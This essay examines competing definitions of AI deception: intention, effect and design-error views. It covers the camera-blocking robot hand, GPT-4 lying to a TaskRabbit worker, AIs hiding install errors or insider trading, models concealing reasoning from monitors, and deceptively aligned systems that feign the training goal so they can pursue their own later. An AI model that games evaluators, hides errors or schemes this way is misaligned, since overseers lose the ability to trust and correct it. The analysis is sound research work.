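Someone could object that this test is applied to the wrong thing. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes an agent in this framework as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A network with training switched off does not adapt, but the network and the training algorithm together do, and they did so when OpenAI drew white lines in the scene. If we treat the pair as a single agent and arrange for every clip to win approval, any other movement would earn as much as the staged grasp. On this view, the pair meets the 2024 test for intending both the approval and the evaluator's false belief as a step towards it, so the hand did deceive its evaluators.

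On this reading, everything that training reinforces because of its effect on an observer counts as intended. The intention view would then agree with the effect view about trained systems in almost every case, and there would be little reason to have both. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural definition matches their definition in terms of an agent's own beliefs only if the agent is robustly optimal, which means roughly that it would still choose well if its surroundings changed. A policy that had learned a trick for one camera angle shows no sign of this robustness. If intention is to pick out something distinctive, the test should be applied to the trained network alone.

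Ofria's digital organisms fail more clearly. They would have stopped copying during the test even if Ofria had decided to spare every mutant. They also show how little something must do to count as a believer under the functional definition. The automatic test spared mutants that looked slow and would have deleted them if it had detected their true speed, so on a literal reading of the definition, the test believed that they were slow.

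### What a purpose predicts

The intention view helps engineers distinguish systems that are likely to respond differently to the same repair, which is more useful to them than only settling who deserves blame.

When a system intends someone to have a false belief, its present behaviour is only one way of achieving that aim. If a designer blocks that way, the system has a reason to look for another, possibly one that training never rewarded. The coffee robot would likewise look for another way to get coffee if the cupboard were locked. The staged grasp was different. It stopped earning approval once evaluators could judge depth, and OpenAI reported no substitute. Ofria's organisms did find a second way past the test, but through random mutation and selection.

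This argument doesn't depend on machines being conscious or morally responsible, but it does depend on being able to tell which systems have the aim. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions, which weakens a definition that was attractive because it relied on behaviour.

### Strategic deception and DeepMind's mistakes

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, adopted a version of this view for similar reasons. The everyday idea of deception includes exaggeration and petty lying, which would be undesirable in an AI system but not necessarily catastrophic. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) therefore defines a narrower concept, *strategic deception*, as attempting to systematically cause false beliefs in another entity in order to accomplish some outcome.

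Apollo's definition differs from that of Ward, Toni and Belardinelli in three ways. An attempt is enough, so a system that tries and fails to fool its designer still counts. It does not separately require that the deceiver disbelieve the claim. It also replaces "intentionally" with "in order to accomplish some outcome", which Apollo's researchers describe as "nearly identical in theory but much clearer to determine in practice". They treat strategic deception as a matter of degree, with more consistent and better planned deception counting as more strategic. They exclude a pathological liar who tells incoherent lies to many people about different things, but they include the case in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 lied to a worker on the odd-job platform TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs.

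Whether an AI is being deceptive depends partly on what it understands, as two examples from Apollo Research show. In the first, a user asks an AI to book a flight to Canada. The AI understands the request but would rather send the user to Germany, so it books a flight there and claims that there were none to Canada. In the second, the AI wants to help but doesn't know how to book flights. It clicks on the first thing containing the word "Canada" and buys a ticket from London to the United States with Air Canada. Both users get the wrong ticket, but only the first AI lies to get its way. Apollo lists the first example as an edge case of deceptive alignment, in which a system uses strategic deception to pursue goals that its designers did not intend. It lists the second as a case without deceptive alignment.

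Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), seems at first to make the same distinction. It separates *misalignment*, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from *mistakes*, in which it causes such harm without knowing. A misaligned system might give confident answers that it knows are wrong but that stand up to human scrutiny. An AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. The distinction is meant to guide the choice of remedy. Testing and gradual deployment work well against mistakes, whereas the plan treats a misaligned system as an untrusted insider.

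But Shah and colleagues use "know" in a much wider sense than usual. They say a system knowingly causes harm if it does so for an *intrinsic reason* that its designers would not endorse. A reason is intrinsic if it is present in the system or its training process. Suppose an AI jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral. That is a mistake, because the reason for the harm lies in the surroundings. A faulty reward function is part of the training process, so if the staged grasp had caused harm, it would have counted as misalignment, even if the policy represented nothing about the evaluator.

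The speech recogniser that failed on British accents probably belongs in the same category, since Shah and colleagues list flawed training data among the intrinsic reasons. One of their examples of misalignment is loan software biased against minority groups. It is strange to say that such programs do harm knowingly. The grouping still makes some practical sense, because in all these cases a designer can look for the cause in the system and its training, without studying where it was used. DeepMind's distinction is therefore not a test of intention, and Shah and colleagues say that misalignment in their sense is broader than deception. A reader who took "knowingly" in the everyday sense would put the robot hand in the wrong category.

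### Does software without a mind only have bugs?

In Mind Matters' *Machines Never Lie but Programmers… Sometimes*, the software architect Brendan Dixon objects to Roff's claim that AI agents can learn to deceive. He imagines an engineer reporting that the company's product lied to a customer because it "tricked" them into deleting text they were trying to copy and paste. Dixon would tell the engineer to fix the bug.

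The argument behind the joke is that deception requires intention and purpose, and so a mind, which no machine has. On this view, a wrong or unexpected result from an AI system is a bug, and calling it deception makes an ordinary failure sound like an advance. Dixon agrees with Roff that people should prepare for such failures and objects only to the word "deception".

The premise about minds rests on the claim that minds do not arise from matter. Many philosophers would reject that claim, but the conclusion about the robot hand doesn't depend on it. Someone who thinks machines could have minds can still deny that the hand deceived anyone, arguing that its policy would have done the same whatever the evaluator thought. Dixon's label, "bug", is right at least in that the hand was not a deceiver, but the word usually suggests that a program departed from its instructions, and the hand did what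 its reward favoured.

The conclusion is harder to defend for a system that has beliefs and goals in a functional sense. It is controversial whether any current system does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for researchers who try to explain networks by uncovering their internal mechanisms. One response is to weaken the definition of deception so that it no longer requires mental states, but researchers who hope to detect deception inside a network already assume that its internal states matter. The alternative is to look for states that function as beliefs and intentions. To count as a belief, a state must carry information about whether a statement is true, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. The paper cites the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, who argue that a state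 can meet such requirements to different degrees and so be more or less like a belief.

Suppose a system keeps track of what is true and what its user thinks, and chooses its answers for their effect on the user's beliefs. Dixon could say that this only imitates deceit, because there is no real mind behind it, and the functional account does not refute that. But engineers also infer from the word "bug" what kind of repair to expect, and Dixon's label would hide the fact that this system needs a different repair from the copy-and-paste fault. That fault will be gone once someone corrects the code that causes it. If an engineer removes one misleading answer from this system, it may produce another that serves the same end, so the engineer will have to find and change whatever is choosing the answers.

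His worry about responsibility is more convincing. A company that described its product as deceptive might hope to shift the blame onto the machine. Still, an employer can be answerable for a salesman who lies to customers, and the salesman's having a mind does not excuse the employer. Developers can likewise remain responsible for what they release, whatever people call its behaviour.

### A system that says what pleases

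Language models often tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In one experiment that Shah and colleagues describe, users asked a model to comment on an argument and told it whether they liked the argument. The model's assessment agreed with the user's view 80 per cent of the time. This may be because part of the model infers how the user feels, while no part evaluates whether the argument is good.

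If that is right, then under the traditional definition the model does not deceive a user when it praises their bad argument, because it doesn't believe the argument is bad. Under Carson's looser version, the model is in the same position as Michael at the bridge, and it can deceive the user even though it has no opinion of the argument. Whether it does depends on whether it intends the user to believe something false.

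Assume that the model does aim at approval and that the 2024 test would show this. A false belief then counts as intended only if it is a means to that approval, which depends on why the user is pleased. Some users enjoy agreement even when they know it is empty, so any false belief they form about the argument is a side effect, like Alice's car. Others are pleased only because they think the model has read the argument and judged it to be good. Their approval depends on a false belief about the model, not the argument, and that belief would be false even if the argument were excellent. On the intention view, sycophancy is therefore deceptive in some cases and not in others, and a researcher who checks only whether the praise was accurate could miss the deception.

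Apollo Research would not call a sycophantic model strategically deceptive without evidence that it flatters people to further some goal, since its sycophancy may come from patterns in its training data, much as a gender bias may. But Apollo does count a model as strategically deceptive if its goal is to seem aligned to its designers, even if it has no further plan for using their trust. Apollo calls this case "basically akin to sycophancy". The two models could give the same flattering answers in every recorded conversation.

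### Systematic misleading that nobody intended

Critics of the intention view object that it excludes too many cases. The Venetian women, the robot hand and Ofria's organisms all misled observers regularly, and for a reason. If none of them deceived anybody, we can only call them "misleading", a word that also covers an umpire who gets one call in a hundred wrong. But the umpire's errors are accidents, whereas the robot hand's staged grasp became common because it fooled people. An engineer needs to know this difference, and using the same word for both obscures it.

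Defenders can answer that they are free to add another term, and one already exists. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an *incentive to deceive* without mentioning beliefs or intentions. Roughly, one agent has such an incentive if its best strategy influences another agent only through what that agent can learn from it, and that agent would have acted differently after seeing the truth. The definition covers an AI that misleads a person as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions, a case that the account based on direct intent would leave out.

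Their main example is an AI that is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with a human who can switch it off. The AI gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if it is switched off. It also gains 1 if its behaviour suits its type and loses 1 if it does not. An unaligned AI that reveals its type by refusing to help gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it helps and the human leaves it on, it gets −1 + 10 = 9. In equilibrium the AI always helps and the human never switches it off, although a human who could see its type would switch it off half the time. The incentive to mislead comes from the structure of the game and does not depend on what goes on inside the AI.

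Much of the disagreement is about which of the two terms deserves the name "deception". But some of it goes beyond naming, because training can remove the intention to mislead without stopping the system from misleading people. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that trades on the stock market and is trained with rewards for making money and penalties for being caught trading on inside information. Training may then select a system that honestly believes its trades were legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraud. When an auditor asks, it sincerely denies any wrongdoing.

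By the third condition, this system is not a deceiver, and neither is the umpire, because it believes what it tells the auditor. But training gave it this false belief because the belief helped it keep the profits and avoid the penalty. If the designer had started with a system that lied about its trades, and measured progress by counting intentional deceptions, training would appear to have solved the problem. The auditor would be as wrong as before, and might find the new system harder to catch because it would no longer contain knowledge that contradicted its answer. A designer who adopts the intention view therefore has to track what training rewards as well as what the system intends.

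## Misleading as the designer's mistake

The imagined trading system forgot its own fraud because its designer penalised only the fraud that auditors caught. A penalty based on a complete record of its trades might have produced an honest trader. On the *design-error view*, misleading behaviour that the training signal rewarded is a failure of specification and should be described as one, because the designer rewarded something other than what they wanted. This view does not imply that machines are incapable of deceit. Its clearest statements come from people who worry a good deal about deceptive AI and want to reserve the word "deception" for systems that have goals of their own to protect.

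### Two things called deception

*Framings of Deceptive Alignment*, a post on a web forum for AI safety research, describes two things that people call deception. In *Goodhart deception*, named after Goodhart's law, a system learns a behaviour that tricks its evaluator into giving a high reward. It needs no goal or agency to do so. In *consequentialist deception*, usually called deceptive alignment, a system acquires an objective that differs from the one its designer intended. It behaves as its designer intended during training so that the training algorithm doesn't overwrite that objective and people don't switch the system off before it can pursue the objective later.

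The post classifies the robot hand example as Goodhart deception and predicts that this kind of failure will become a bigger problem as tasks get harder to do and to check.

Researchers call Goodhart deception a failure of *outer alignment*, because the reward was wrong. Consequentialist deception is a failure of *inner alignment*, because the system had a goal other than the one the reward specified. One commenter on the post preferred the names "outer deception" and "inner deception" for this reason.

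Another commenter questioned whether Goodhart and consequentialist deception belonged in the same class. The commenter said that Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper that introduced deceptive alignment, uses "deception" only for a relation between a model and its training process. The model must represent the training objective and pursue it as a means to something else, whether or not a human is observing. The robot hand would then be an AI that learned to do something people misunderstand. The post's author agreed that the two kinds were "close to unrelated", and had separated them because people saw current systems doing the Goodhart kind and inferred that they might be doing the consequentialist kind too. The only connection the author still saw was that Goodhart deception shows that AI systems can trick people. That is weak evidence about plotting, because the hand's trick required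 so little.

A further comment pointed out that consequentialist deception is also a kind of Goodharting. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal:

- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes the proxy to unusual values, where it no longer tracks the goal as it did in ordinary conditions.
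- *Causal*: the designer's own intervention changes how the proxy and the goal are connected.
- *Adversarial*: another agent, with different goals, breaks the link.

A system that plays along to protect its own goal is an example of the adversarial kind. The staged grasp looks more like the extremal kind. A hand that covered the ball had presumably often gripped it, until training pushed the hand into positions where covering the ball no longer meant gripping it. The comment is therefore right that "Goodhart" is a poor label for only one of the two kinds, but they would still differ under another name, because only one involves an agent working against the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant also argue that nobody can avoid the regressional kind, since any inexact measure will diverge from the goal under strong enough selection. Some of what this view calls the designer's mistake is therefore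 unavoidable.

### Camouflage

*Deceptive failures short of full catastrophe*, another forum post, uses the term *camouflage* for failures that arise because it is hard to reward "don't do X" without also rewarding "don't let me see you do X". If a designer penalises X whenever they notice it, a system can avoid the penalty by not doing X or by doing it out of sight. The post treats camouflage as a subset of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the objective as written but not as meant. Camouflage differs from other specification gaming in that people end up with false beliefs about how the system behaves. A model can engage in camouflage without planning ahead, knowing that it is in training or expecting to be deployed.

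The post counts both the robot hand and Ofria's organisms as camouflage. Its author finds the organisms more worrying and is frustrated by how often people cite the hand in discussions of deception, because the trick was very easy to catch and people are often unclear about which kind of deception it is supposed to illustrate.

The post's other example is the friendliness of chatbots. The author asked a language model how to report flaws to the laboratory that had built it. The model made up a plausible procedure, and when the author followed it, the model sent a friendly confirmation thanking them for the report. This fooled the author, at least briefly, even though they were looking for inputs that would make the model fail. The example fits the definition less well than the others. The designers wanted a friendly model and got one, and the author gives no evidence that training rewarded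 invented procedures because users believed them. Friendliness made the invention more convincing, but the invention may have been an ordinary hallucination.

A more serious case might arise if designers relied on a model's written reasoning to check its safety. If they kept training until the reasoning looked safe, the model might stop writing down the dangerous parts, or some words might gradually acquire meanings that the overseers did not recognise. The designers would have selected for reasoning that looks safe to them, the same mistake that produced the staged grasp.

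Camouflage overlaps with failures of *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot adequately check. In the comments on the post, its author gave examples of each without the other. The robot hand is camouflage but not a failure of scalable oversight, because a person with a better view could easily have judged the grasp. A company that releases a system and hopes for the best has failed at oversight, but this is not camouflage, since the company has not selected for anything that looks good. The author thinks most failures of scalable oversight are also camouflage, because people tried to select for good results and got results that looked good to the overseer.

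### Training on what the evaluator believes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of this mistake. It starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that companies now use to train chatbots. Lang and colleagues assume that the system sees everything that happens but the evaluator sees only part of it, whereas earlier analyses assumed that the evaluator sees everything.

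Let $s$ stand for everything that happens in one attempt at a task, and let the return $G(s)$ be how good that is by the evaluator's own values. The evaluator sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a video from one angle. From it they form a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, which gives a probability to each course of events $s'$ that might lie behind the video. They then judge the attempt by the return they expect, given that belief:

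$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

When the evaluator compares two clips, the chance that they prefer one of them depends on the difference between these believed returns. The training algorithm wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ and treats it as $G$. The designer wants a policy $\pi$ with a high average true return $J(\pi)$, but training looks for one with a high average believed return $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$:

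$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}[G(s)], \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}[G_{\text{obs}}(s)]$$

The evaluator can be wrong in two directions. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which an attempt looks better than it was, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it looks worse:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\ G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

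Writing $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$ for the averages under a policy, Lang and colleagues compare the policy that training produces with the policy that is truly best, and define two kinds of failure:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the trained policy has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy, and a higher believed return.
- *Overjustification*: the trained policy has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy, and a lower true return.

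In one example from "When Your AIs Deceive You", an assistant installs software while a user reads the log. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log, so when the log does not mention a package, the user cannot tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the user thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the assistant learns in training to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant asks for detailed logging. A suspicious user takes silence as a sign that the assistant skipped the job, so the assistant learns to produce a long log that the user would rather not read, which is called overjustification. If the user instead trusts silence too much, the assistant can skip the installation and appear to have succeeded.

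Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gave household examples of both failures in a podcast interview, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024). A child who sweeps dirt under the couch inflates the parents' view of how clean the house is. A child who keeps carrying a broom past parents who are trying to watch television is overjustifying, because the parents learn something true but the child disrupts their viewing to show it.

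### The theorem and its limits

The main theorem concerns a trained policy that has the highest believed return but not the highest true return. If the truly best policy does not have the highest believed return, and the same events always look the same to the evaluator, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any course of events, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over everything a policy does gives

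$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so the right-hand side is larger. The left-hand side must be larger too, which means the overestimation error went up, the underestimation error went down, or both. An increase in overestimation together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and a decrease in underestimation together with the lower $J$ meets that of overjustification.

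The result also depends on idealised assumptions: unlimited comparison data, training that finds the optimal policy, and a single evaluator with fixed values who makes random errors exactly as the choice formula predicts. Lang and colleagues call this model of human choice optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also acknowledge that people do not really form beliefs about whole sequences of events in a complex environment. The theorem does not cover policies that training has only partly optimised, as in most real systems.

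The theorem follows from the definitions by simple algebra, so much depends on whether "deceptive" is the right word for what they define. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, noticed that a policy can give people false beliefs without counting as deceptive if the best policy would have misled them at least as much. Emmons explained that any definition needs a comparison. A system that does nothing leaves you ignorant of the name on page 79 of the phone book, but it would be odd to call it deceptive just because another system could have read the book aloud. Comparing with the best policy limits the definition to facts that bear on what the evaluator wants. It also makes deceptive inflation partly a measure of how far training has departed from the designer's goal, which is not part of the ordinary idea of deceit.

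Emmons told Filan that the definition is deliberately neutral about what goes on inside the agent. Lang and colleagues call these behaviours "deceptive", a word they borrow from Park and colleagues, so their label matches the effect view. But they trace the behaviours partly to the training method's wrong assumption that the evaluator saw everything. Someone who holds the design-error view can accept all the mathematics and object only to the label.

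### The same policy under two evaluators

An invented example shows why that objection is tempting. Suppose a robot earns a return of 1 for actually grasping a ball and 0 otherwise. An open policy keeps the ball in view and succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and the evaluator judges each attempt correctly. An occluding policy puts the hand between the ball and the camera and succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. All its clips look alike, and the evaluator believes each has a 90 per cent chance of being a successful grasp.

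| Policy | True success rate | Score from the mistaken evaluator | Score once the evaluator understands the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 70% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Occluding | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Training with the mistaken evaluator selects the occluding policy. Nine in ten of its clips show failures that the evaluator overrates by 0.9, so the average overestimation error over all clips is 0.81. The other clips show successes that the evaluator underrates by 0.1, so the average underestimation error is 0.01. The difference, 0.8, equals the gap between the believed return of 0.9 and the true return of 0.1. The open policy has no error of either kind and a lower believed return, so the occluding policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation.

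Now suppose the evaluator learns that only one in ten of this policy's blocked clips shows a real grasp. The policy's score falls to 0.1, and training selects the open policy instead. Only the evaluator's understanding has changed. The evaluator still cannot tell which blocked clips show a grasp, but its overestimates and underestimates now average 0.09 each and cancel out. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the evaluator knows the policy and the environment and reasons perfectly about them, the believed return equals the true return. They describe this condition as unrealistic.

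The evaluator in the example could learn much less and still fix the problem. Training selects the open policy as soon as the evaluator's estimate for the blocked clips drops below 70 per cent. At 60 per cent, the evaluator would still be badly wrong about the occluding policy, but training would produce the right one.

The evaluator's original belief may also have been reasonable. Perhaps hands rarely blocked the view early in training, and when one did, it was holding the ball nine times in ten. Training would then have made the belief false by producing more and more clips in which the hand blocked the view without grasping the ball. In that case, the designer's error was to assume that a blocked view would still indicate a grasp after training began to exploit that relationship.

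Distrusting every blocked view is not a good remedy. Suppose there is also a skilled policy that grasps the ball 80 per cent of the time but happens to block the camera. An evaluator who gives every blocked clip a 10 per cent chance of success will score this policy at 0.1, and training will choose the open policy, which succeeds less often. This is overjustification, which Emmons agreed in the interview can be seen as a tax on being cautious about what an AI is doing. To avoid it, the evaluator would have to learn which policy produced a clip or get a better view of the ball.

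### Reinterpreting the ratings

A designer could also leave the evaluator's mistake uncorrected and change what training infers from the ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes assigning feedback to the behaviour the evaluator believed they saw. If the evaluator approves of a hand in front of a ball, and the designer knows that the evaluator thinks the hand is holding the ball, then the approval is evidence that the evaluator values holding it, so training should reward holding the ball.

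Lang and Forré describe events by features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. For each feature $\omega$, let $\lambda_\omega(s)$ be how strongly it is really present, $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ how strongly the evaluator believes it is present after seeing observation $o$, and $R_\omega$ how much the evaluator values it. The true return and the evaluator's rating are then

$$G(s) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(s)\, R_\omega, \qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

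The same values $R_\omega$ appear in both, so a designer who knows what the evaluator believes can calculate these values from the ratings. In the invented example, the evaluator rates a blocked clip at 0.9 and is 90% confident that the grasp happened, so a real grasp must be worth 1. If the designer then scores the policies by real grasps, the occluding policy gets 0.1 and the open policy gets 0.7, even though the evaluator is still mistaken.

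With several features, the ratings may not be enough to work out how much each one matters to the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator also cares about scratches on the ball, but no clip ever leads them to think the ball has a scratch. The designer then can't learn from the ratings how much scratches matter to them. One clip in which the evaluator believes they see a scratch would be enough, even if the ball were unmarked, provided that the designer knew about the false belief. Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator's beliefs *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity of this kind. They prove that a model is complete if the true features of every possible course of events are weighted sums of the features that the evaluator believes in across the observations. The evaluator's beliefs can therefore be false, as long as they are varied enough.

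Lang and colleagues had already tested an earlier version of the idea on the software-installation examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four settings they report, while training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant has suppressed error messages, so separate values for the two cases could not be worked out from the ratings. Their theory also predicted some ambiguity in one of the three successful settings, and they attributed that success to luck.

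This is a small proof of concept, and nobody knows a real evaluator's beliefs that precisely. Lang and colleagues prove that if no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. Lang and Forré loosen the requirement further. A designer can use a model that *covers* the evaluator's true belief model, meaning it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. They make a preliminary proposal to build such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained AI model.

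Their method also needs information about what really happened. A designer who could easily tell whether the hand was holding the ball would have rewarded holding it from the start. The method would be most useful where a large AI model represents such facts and the evaluator cannot see them, but the designer would then have to trust the model's representations.

### What the repair leaves undone

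The greatest strength of the design-error view is that the engineer looks for the fault in what the evaluator sees or believes, or in how training uses the evaluator's answers. All the remedies in the invented example work without anyone finding out what goes on inside the policy, and so did the white lines that OpenAI added to the robot's scene.

The mathematics can also rule out a remedy. Lang and colleagues give an example in which no pattern of ratings leads to the best policy. In a simplified version, action A always turns on a red light, action B always turns on a green one, and action C, the best of the three, usually turns on the green light but occasionally the red. The evaluator sees only the lights. If they rate green above red, training chooses B, because B always turns on the green light, and if they rate red above green, it chooses A. Teaching this evaluator to give different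 ratings would not help, so the designer has to change what the evaluator sees.

But a better measure does not necessarily produce a system that keeps its designer well informed. *Deceptive failures short of full catastrophe* distinguishes "I'm not trying to deceive you" from "I'm trying not to deceive you", and compares this to a robot with a wireless stop button. If the designer makes the robot's rewards the same whether or not anyone presses the button, the robot will not resist, but it also has no reason to stay within range of the signal. Similarly, a system that gains nothing from misleading people may still do nothing to correct their false beliefs, and if it can reason about deception, it might start doing so when circumstances change.

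### The gullible victim

Critics can object that a fault in the designer's measure does not cancel the system's deception. Similarly, an art dealer who passes off a crude forgery as genuine commits fraud even if the buyer hardly looks at it.

The objection exposes a weakness in the argument from the invented example. The occluding policy behaved identically with both evaluators, but that does not show that the fault lay entirely with the mistaken one. The dealer could also behave identically with a careless buyer and an expert and fool only the first, and nobody would infer from this that the dealer was innocent. Successful deception always depends partly on the victim, so it can have taken place even if a better-informed victim would have escaped it.

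A bad measure and a deception can also occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a story, possibly untrue, in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. The authorities had designed a poor incentive, but a breeder who let an official believe that a farmed snake was wild also deceived that official.

Someone who holds the design-error view can reply that fraud requires a person who knows what the victim believes and relies on it, as the dealer and the breeder do. Without such a person, the victim has simply made a mistake. Filan raised a similar point with Emmons: under the definition of deceptive inflation, whether a policy counts as deceptive can depend on how badly the human forms beliefs. Emmons imagined a robot that only opens a refrigerator door, but whose owner somehow concludes that it has cleaned the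 whole house. Emmons added, however, that if the owner's mistake earned the robot more approval, and training made it open the door more often as a result, that would be the kind of deception the definition is meant to capture.

Emmons therefore puts the training process in the fraudster's role, as biologists do with natural selection when they say that one firefly deceives another. Someone who holds the design-error view can treat the AI case differently because a designer chose the robot's evaluator, camera and training algorithm and can change all three, whereas nobody chose the signals that a male firefly responds to, and he cannot revise them. If the training process is the fraudster, its victim is the designer who set it up, which sounds much more like an accident than a fraud. If the designer knew that the approvals were worthless and used them to sell the robot, there would be a real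 fraudster, namely the designer.

The reply succeeds for the robot hand because its policy probably represented nothing about the evaluator. The scores in the invented example cannot show this. A policy that tracked what the evaluator believed, and blocked the camera to exploit that belief, would also score 0.9 with the mistaken evaluator and 0.1 with the informed one. To tell the two kinds of policy apart, the designer would need evidence about how the policy selects its actions.

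## Whose objectives count, the observer's or the designer's

Writers disagree about whether deceptiveness is a property that an engineer could find by examining a system alone, or a relation between the system and something else. Even complete knowledge of how a policy selects its actions would not settle this. Those who treat deceptiveness as a relation have to say what the system is related to. It could be the observer who forms the belief or the designer, but the best-known definition in AI safety uses the training objective.

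### Deceptive alignment and the training objective

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the term *deceptive alignment* for a danger that arises when a trained network is itself an optimiser. An optimiser, in their sense, searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is also a search, for networks that score well on the *base objective*, such as the reward. If training finds a network that is an optimiser, that network's objective may differ from the base objective.

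A deceptively aligned network acts as if it shared the base objective to protect its own objective. It has a reason to do this if it has learned that training will change it when it scores badly, and if its objective covers what happens after the next change.

Their example is a robot that starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, at the top left, but its own goal is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and training can change the robot only after the first and second. The robot knows all this. If it goes to B during training, it acquires A as its new goal, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs and then to B, it reaches B three times. By the same arithmetic, the robot reaches B more often by waiting whenever more than one run follows training, however long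 training lasts.

Nobody in this example believes anything false. The training algorithm changes the robot after some moves and not others, but it has no beliefs about the robot's goals. In a real project, a designer would probably see the good scores and wrongly conclude that the system shared the intended goal, but the definition doesn't require that mistake. The network doesn't need to know about the designer either. Hubinger and colleagues say it need not even infer that a training algorithm exists, as long as it models the pressure on its behaviour and expects that pressure to end.

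In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger used an analogy from Ajeya Cotra to separate deceptive alignment from ordinary dishonesty. A child inherits a large business and must choose someone to run it. Some candidates really want to help. Others, the sycophants, will report false facts to make the business look healthy to the child, but they have no further plan. The schemers act helpful until they have control, then use the business for their own purposes. Hubinger counts the sycophants as dishonest but only the schemers as deceptively aligned. He also called deceptive alignment "in some sense, a subset of dishonesty". That description fits the schemers, who have someone to fool, better than it fits the robot in the grid.

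### A fraudster that does what its reward asks

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote the post *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* because he saw people confusing the two ideas. He uses "deception" for any case in which an AI knowingly gives a person false or misleading information. In his example, a designer gives an AI a real bank account, rewards it when the balance rises, and penalizes it when the balance falls. Byrnes supposes that future training methods make this work, and that the AI learns to send strangers targeted emails that trick them into wiring it money.

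The emails are full of deliberate lies, but the AI has no secret goal to protect, because it wants money and is rewarded for making it. It might not even know that it is an AI in training, just as human fraudsters need not know about evolution. Byrnes concludes that the AI is deceptive but probably not deceptively aligned.

The distinction affects how people read forecasts. Byrnes cites several estimates of the probability of deceptive alignment by default, including one below 1 per cent and one of roughly 25 per cent, without taking a side. Even the lowest estimate doesn't mean that AI systems will rarely deceive people. Byrnes expects powerful systems that deal with people to deceive them sometimes unless someone takes specific steps to prevent it.

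Conversely, a model can be deceptively aligned without having deceived anyone yet. One commenter on the post imagines a language model that realises it is in training and gives its best answers so that training will leave its goals alone. It deceives someone only later, when an evaluator asks about its goals and it claims to want humans to flourish. Another commenter objects to Byrnes's description of deceptive alignment, in which the AI produces good outputs "in order to create that impression", namely that training is going well. The original definition, in the 2019 paper, does not require the AI to be trying to create an impression.

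### Apollo's designer

Apollo Research keeps the term "deceptive alignment" but defines it relative to the designer's goals instead of the training objective. It reasons that designers control training and would change the objective if their own goals changed.

Apollo defines the designer as the entity responsible for shaping the AI's goals. This usually means the organisations that train and fine-tune a model, write its standing instructions or build the software around it. A user who creates a dataset for fine-tuning the model also counts as a designer, but a user who asks for a summary does not, because that goal is neither permanent nor significant. A model can therefore have several designers who want different things. If a laboratory trains a model to be candid and a customer then fine-tunes it to flatter, the model may be aligned with the customer and misaligned with the laboratory.

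Apollo's short definition of deceptive alignment is pursuing unintended goals through strategic deception. The target can be anyone who could affect whether the AI succeeds, including a user, and need not be the designer. In one example, a professor sets an exam to find out whether students understand the course. The students, who only want to pass, act as if they care about the material until the exam is over, which makes them deceptively aligned with respect to the professor.

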